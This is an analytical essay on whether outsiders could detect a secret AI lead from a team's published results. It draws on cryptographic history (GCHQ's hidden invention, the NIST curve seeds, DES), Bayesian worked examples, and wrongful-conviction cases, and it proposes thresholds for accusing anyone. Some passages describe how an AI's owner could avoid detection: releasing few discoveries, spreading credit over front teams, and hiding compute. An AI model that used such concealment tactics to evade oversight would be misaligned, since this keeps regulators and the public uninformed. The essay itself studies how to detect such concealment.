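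James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrote two papers in 1970 on the possibility of public-key cryptography. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised essentially the RSA algorithm in 1973, four years before Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced it, according to The Aperiodical. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography publicly in 1976 without knowing of the British work. GCHQ did not disclose that work until December 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

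For 24 years outsiders had almost nothing to examine. When the cryptographer Matt Blaze learned of Ellis's account, he said he had occasionally heard "spook-types" say "non-secret encryption", GCHQ's name for the idea (Blaze, 1997, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*). Only someone who already knew what the phrase meant would have recognized it as a clue. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

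Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British had not seen how useful public-key encryption would be for distributing keys, and had not thought of digital signatures. He adds that the 1997 announcement left open whether the NSA had the idea first. A company that publishes an AI's theorem under human names gives outsiders more evidence, because they can read the theorem. If it only uses the AI internally, they may have as little evidence as cryptographers had before 1997.

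### Suspicious numbers with an ordinary origin

In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The NSA had supplied a number called a seed for each curve, without explaining how it had chosen them. A hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turned each seed into one of the coefficients in the curve's equation. This prevented anyone from choosing the coefficient directly, but someone who secretly knew of a class of weak curves could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

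The suspicion was reasonable because, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the NSA did put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. In 2007, two cryptographers at Microsoft showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could hold a secret number for predicting its output, and in 2013 leaked documents appeared to confirm the backdoor. So unexplained numbers from the NSA could be dangerous in one standard and harmless in another.

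The best available explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves by hashing a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and had then forgotten the wording. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer, offered a bounty for the wording in 2023. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, quoted an online comment by Thomas Ptacek, who wrote that a true conspiracy theorist would be certain that nobody would find the phrase. There was no phrase to find, so the prediction would have been right, though for the wrong reason.

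*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the phrase. In under half an hour, the model traced the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator that takes its starting value from a computer's clock. For the widely used curve P-256, the generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and its 1,842nd candidate became the seed. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program.

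The discovery leaves very little room for a backdoor. Suppose the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it. That gives

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰ choices.

The best-known theory of how the agency might have rigged the curves required about 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many. It is still odd that the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published. Valsorda allowed for this by counting 16 candidates instead of one.

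His post also shows how easily an AI discovery can look human even when nobody is hiding the AI's role. It credits ten Anthropic employees by name and does not mention Claude, although Anthropic named the model in the title of its own announcement, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

### What the correct inferences had in common

| Case | What outsiders could see | What they inferred | Time taken | Were they right? |
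|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | An unsigned solution | Newton wrote it | Months | Yes |
| Flyorov | Fission papers had disappeared | Secret work on a bomb | About 2 years | Yes |
| DES | The full tables, but not the design rules | At first, a possible trap-door | Before adoption | No sign of one |
| DES | The same tables, after a new attack became public | The designers knew the attack | About 15 years | Yes |
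| Flame | A forged certificate | An unpublished attack on MD5 | Days, but about 2 years after first use | Yes |
| Public-key cryptography | Almost nothing | Nothing | GCHQ disclosed it after 24 years | They missed it |
| Curve seeds | Unexplained numbers | A possible backdoor | 26 years to settle | Almost certainly not |

The people who inferred the secret correctly knew the subject unusually well. Flyorov had made a discovery in nuclear fission, and Stevens had helped invent the attack he expected to find. All but Flyorov also had an object they could examine for as long as they liked.

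Expertise and access weren't enough for DES, however. Capable people had the complete tables in 1976 and saw that something was odd, but outsiders couldn't recognise what the tables were good for until differential cryptanalysis was published. The tables, which had raised fears of a trap-door, then became evidence of good design. Outsiders may suspect the wrong secret until they have a theory that explains the anomaly.

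An AI discovery could pose the same problem. If a drug or a battery works for reasons that nobody outside the company understands, experts may notice that it is odd without being able to say what its makers knew. They might have to wait until public science or public AI caught up, and by then the covert lead would have shrunk or disappeared. They would also have to work out whether a person or a machine made the discovery, which none of these cases required. The hidden knowledge behind the DES tables and the Flame certificate could have belonged to people, and close study of either object would not have shown whether a person or a machine had found it. Measuring the style of a proof has the same limitation, even when the proof is public.

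These cases can't provide a success rate, because famous successes are a biased sample. Suppose outsiders inferred ten of 100 technical secrets. If all ten became famous and the owners later disclosed five of the other 90, a historian would know of fifteen secrets and calculate a success rate of two-thirds, although the true rate was one in ten. Outsiders know they missed GCHQ's invention of public-key cryptography only because GCHQ disclosed it. False suspicions are also undercounted, because people rarely retell those that came to nothing, and many are never settled by evidence as clear as a list of timestamps.

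## Whether the combined evidence would reveal a hidden AI

An observer of a suspicious discovery will more often have several weak clues than one good one. A team might have published a surprising number of theorems, in an odd style, that public models cannot reproduce. The hope that such clues would together expose a covert lead rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A much stronger AI noticeably raises its owner's output of discoveries.
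2. The owner releases enough of them for outsiders to notice.
3. Outsiders can link the released discoveries to one source.
4. No innocent explanation fits the record as well as a covert lead does.

The conclusion follows if all four are true, but each can fail.

OpenAI's releases of August and October 2026 support the first premise well in mathematics. However, other teams have public AI, so a secret model makes its owner stand out only if it solves many problems that public models can't. Astra's ten results would not have made its owner stand out, but Astra was only about a month ahead of the public frontier, and the premise concerns an AI that is much further ahead. Such a model should at least make a visible difference in mathematics. Its effect in drug design could be just as large but take a decade to reach the market.

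### How much an owner would release

Governments face a similar choice with military secrets such as cracked codes, spies and new weapons, because using them usually risks exposing them. In the Second World War, for example, the Allies could read German naval messages, but if they had sunk every submarine they located, the Germans would have realised that their cipher was broken. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models when to take this risk and when to save the secret for something more important. The same reasoning suggests that the owner of a secret AI would release only a few discoveries and choose valuable ones.

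An owner who withholds discoveries to avoid exposure gives up what they would have earned. Suppose an owner has 50 discoveries, and each release carries a 3% chance that an invoice, a witness or an author's poor answer reveals the AI. If these chances are independent, the risk of exposure after *n* releases is 1 − 0.97^*n*. Releasing five discoveries instead of all 50 lowers the risk from 78% to 14%, but the owner gives up nine-tenths of the discoveries. The five best might still earn most of the money, though they would also attract the most scrutiny.

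The owner of a hidden AI also has less reason to hold back from using it than someone who has secretly broken a cipher, which helps the observer. An enemy who learns that a cipher is broken will replace it, but an AI keeps working after its exposure. Rivals could still respond by spending more on their own AI. Green and Long write in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they doubt that an adversary could counter it, so a rival's ability to respond would favour concealment.

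The second premise fails completely if the owner never needs to release a discovery. An owner who used the AI only to trade shares or build a better AI would leave outsiders with as little to examine as GCHQ did. The hardware might not reveal the project either. *Additional research for Plan A* concerns a scenario in which the United States and China agree to restrict AI. A reader's comment on it quotes an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a competent Chinese effort could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 36 million chip-hours a day. At 1,000 chip-hours per attempt, that would be enough for 36,000 attempts a day at open problems. Computing power would hardly limit a project of that size, so its owner could choose how many discoveries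 to release.

### One team or many

The third and fourth premises are hard to satisfy together. If one team publishes everything, nobody has to link the results, but observers could attribute them all to that team's talent. The owner could instead spread the credit over many front teams. One team's talent would then not explain all the results, but each team's record might look ordinary.

Outsiders might still find a link. Company registers can reveal a common owner, and a specialist may recognise the same unusual technique in papers by unrelated teams. Front teams also increase the number of people who could talk, a risk that *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* raises too. If 50 people across ten teams know the secret, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. This risk doesn't apply to front teams that don't know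 the secret, like Tegmark's engineers.

### Five results from one team

The fourth premise compares three explanations, so testing it requires a calculation that includes all three. Suppose a team publishes a theorem with a proof that looks like an AI's, and public models fail to prove the theorem. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| | Human work | Undisclosed public AI | Undisclosed stronger AI |
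|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the tests | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of an AI-like proof | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that public models fail | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of both findings | 0.045 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

To update the probability of a stronger AI, the observer multiplies its starting probability by its chance of producing both findings, then divides by the total for all three explanations:

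(0.001 × 0.54) / (0.6 × 0.045 + 0.399 × 0.06 + 0.001 × 0.54) ≈ 1%.

Both tests are needed because proof style cannot distinguish public AI from a stronger one, and the failure of public models cannot distinguish a stronger AI from human work. The two findings are likely to occur together only if a stronger AI produced the result. Even so, the probability of a stronger AI is only 1% after one result, because it started so low. It would rise quickly if the team published more results with the same two findings, each independent of the others.

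| Independent results | Human work | Undisclosed public AI | Undisclosed stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 47% | 1% |
| 2 | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| 3 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 99% |

### Why the five results are rarely independent

A British jury heard a similar calculation at Sally Clark's trial for murdering her two infants. A medical expert squared an estimate of how often cot death occurs in families like hers and told the court that two such deaths would happen in 1 in 73 million families. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) calls this calculation invalid because unknown genetic or environmental factors may make a second death in the same family much more likely. It adds that the rarity of two cot deaths means little on its own, since two murders may be even rarer. A court quashed Clark's conviction in 2003.

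The mathematics magazine Plus estimates the chance of a first cot death at 1 in 1,303 and of a second in the same family at roughly 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 1 in 130,000 that a family will have two. Squaring the first figure would give 1 in 1.7 million, so treating the deaths as independent makes two deaths look 13 times rarer than they are. The trial figure of 1 in 73 million was smaller still because it applied only to families with certain characteristics.

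Five AI-like proofs from one team can also have a common cause. If one human team in twenty always writes like an AI and the others never do, the chance that a human team produces five such proofs is 5%. Treating the proofs as independent would give one in 3.2 million. The common cause might be a taste for hard problems. Li and colleagues found that the share of AI proofs taking a different route from Euclid's rose from 10% for propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. If human proofs also vary more as theorems get harder, a team that likes hard problems will keep producing unusual proofs.

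The failures of public models can have a common cause too, such as a team's harness being better than the observer's.

A team's successes also tend to cluster in hot streaks. Liu and colleagues found that a scientist's two most cited papers are 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as they would be by chance, and *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) confirms the clustering in a different database. A streak with no visible trigger, such as a new grant, is normal and not suspicious in itself. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) tested several triggers, including new topics, new institutions, grants and successful collaborators, and none of them alone could explain when streaks begin.

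The probability of a stronger AI is 99% if the team's five results are independent, 10% if they provide only as much evidence as two independent results, and 1% if a single cause explains all five.

An observer can't assume that the five results are independent just because that seems likely. Suppose the observer is 99% sure they are independent and leaves a 1% chance that they have a single cause, which would make five such results no more surprising than one. The probability of a stronger AI is then about 9%. Independent human work would produce all five results only about once in 5.4 million cases, so a common cause, even if it had only a small chance beforehand, is by far the most likely explanation for such a record from a team without a hidden AI.

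The illustrative probabilities also make the tests look better than they are. Aryal's rates for one feature of Lean proofs are 40% for AI and 26% for human research code. The rough failure rates given earlier for public models are 30% for human work, 10% for public AI and 50% for a stronger AI. With these rates, five independent results would raise the probability of a stronger AI to only about 15%. If the five counted as only two independent results, the probability would stay just below 1%.

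The argument depends on all four premises, so doubts about each one compound. Suppose the first has a 90% chance of being true, the second and third 50% each, and the fourth 40%, with each figure assuming that the earlier premises hold. The combined evidence would then reveal a covert lead only 9% of the time. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that an ordinary public record is weak evidence against a covert lead. An observer who first put the chance of one at 0.1% and then saw nothing unusual should lower that estimate only to about 0.09%.

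### What each test can separate

The next table lists the likelihood ratios from the individual tests. A ratio above 1 favours AI over human work in the second column and a stronger AI over a public one in the third. Several of the ratios are based on small samples or assumptions.

| Finding | AI against human work | Stronger against public AI | What defeats the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement about AI, in mathematics | About 1.3 | 1 | Honest authors often leave it out |
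| Four major results in a year from a typical team | At most 45, using a baseline from before capable AI | Above 1 only if AI-using peers produce fewer | Talent, a hot streak, or credit spread over many teams |
| A text detector's flag, in mathematics | About 1.6 | About 1 | Routine AI editing |
| AI-like formal proofs | About 1.5 | About 1 | Revision by experts |
| Nine of ten drugs pass Phase 1 | 3.6 to 50 | About 1 | A cautious choice of targets |
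| Public models fail to reproduce the result | 1.7 for a stronger AI, 0.3 for a public one | 5 | Problems that suit people better, or a weak harness |
| Authors answer questions poorly | 2.7 to 8 | 1 | Nerves, divided work, or thorough study of the result |
| Private records show where the idea came from | Potentially very high | Very high if they identify the model | No right to see them, or missing and false entries |

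Multiplying the figures in a column would treat them as independent, which was the mistake in the Clark trial. A text flag and an AI-like proof may both mean only that a team used AI to write up its own idea. A high output and the failure of public models may both come from one person's talent. The observer should check whether findings could share a cause before combining them.

Even records that name a secret model may not show how capable it is beyond the work it did. Scher and Thiergart see room for new research on estimating a model's general abilities from limited information about its use.

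### The cost of a false accusation

Hospitals and courts face a similar problem when an unusual number of patients die in the care of one nurse or doctor. Investigators don't know at first whether anyone has committed a crime, let alone who. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, explains how to investigate these cases. Its authors leave it to others to decide whether their advice applies outside medicine, but much of it suits the search for a hidden AI.

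The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk was convicted of murder in 2003 after a criminologist put the chance of so many deaths occurring on her shifts at 1 in 342 million, a figure he reached by multiplying the results from three hospitals. Statisticians later found errors in the data and the method, and the chance may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted her in 2010. According to Green and colleagues, there is good evidence that she was connected with more deaths partly because she was a better nurse than many of her coworkers. A nurse who checks patients more often will find more of them dead during her own shift. A gifted mathematician could likewise be suspected of publishing an AI's work because of their skill.

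Srinivasa Ramanujan would have failed several of the tests in the table. In 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras with no degree, he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of theorems, mostly without proofs. Some were unlike anything Hardy had seen, and Hardy briefly considered fraud. Ramanujan credited a family goddess with some of his ideas, which an observer today might consider evasive. An established professor with the same results could have pointed to decades of earlier work. Accusers are therefore more likely to be wrong about people without a reputation, who are also the least able to defend themselves.

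Ignoring every unusual record would be a mistake too. Doctors noticed that an unusual number of Harold Shipman's patients were dying, but the first police investigation, in 1998, found too little evidence to charge him. Investigators later found that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and altered their medical records, and that someone had changed patients' wills in his favour. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in 2000. The death rate was a good reason to investigate, but the evidence against him came from the records.

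### When to look closer, ask for records and accuse

The right threshold depends on how much harm the observer would do by being wrong. If acting on a correct suspicion brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a false one does harm *C*, acting is worthwhile when the probability *p* satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Looking closer takes little effort and need not affect the authors. If *C* is a hundredth of *B*, the threshold is about 1%, and a single result with both illustrative findings reaches it. The observer can give the problem to more public models while the right versions are still available, and ask specialists about the proof. Green and colleagues recommend keeping experts unaware of any facts irrelevant to their question. Here, that would mean mixing the suspected proof with others and not telling the specialists which one had attracted attention.

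Asking for records takes up the authors' time and implies distrust. If *C* is a ninth of *B*, the threshold is 10%. The request should be private and, ideally, also go to other teams with similar results. Green and colleagues recommend a panel that covers all the relevant expertise and is independent of both the suspect and the employer. For a suspicious theorem, the panel should also be independent of any rival company that raised the alarm. Scher separates methods for finding covert projects from methods for monitoring declared organisations, but a suspicious discovery may need both, since its authors are public and the AI's owner may not be.

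A search that finds nothing should reduce the suspicion. If a search would find direct evidence in 40% of real cases but finds none, a 10% probability of a hidden AI falls to about 6%. Without new evidence, the observer should then stop asking.

A public accusation can end a career, and a false claim that a rival has a secret AI could push companies or governments into a more reckless race. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the evidence should make a hidden AI at least 99% likely before anyone makes the accusation. Five results that only look independent should never be enough, because a 1% doubt about their independence reduces that probability from 99% to 9%. At least one piece of direct evidence should also be required. Chess officials are similarly cautious about accusing players on statistics alone.

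A computing log containing the name of a model unknown to outsiders would be direct evidence of a hidden AI, though the name might be a nickname for an ordinary model. If investigators would find such a log in 20% of real cases and 0.1% of innocent ones, finding one would raise the probability of a hidden AI from 10% to about 96%. That is still below 99%, so the observer should look for confirmation, such as a witness who can say what the model was.

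These thresholds apply to accusations of a covert lead. Undisclosed use of public AI started at 39.9% in the example, so applying a 10% threshold to it would mean demanding records from almost every team. A disclosure form that every author must fill in would be fairer.

An observer may also have good evidence that someone has a stronger AI without knowing who. If a field produces far more breakthroughs than public AI can explain, the observer can publish the count and the method without naming any team. A mistake would still mislead people about the state of AI, but it would not ruin a particular researcher, so a threshold well below 99% is reasonable. Other groups could then check the count against their own data before anyone was accused.
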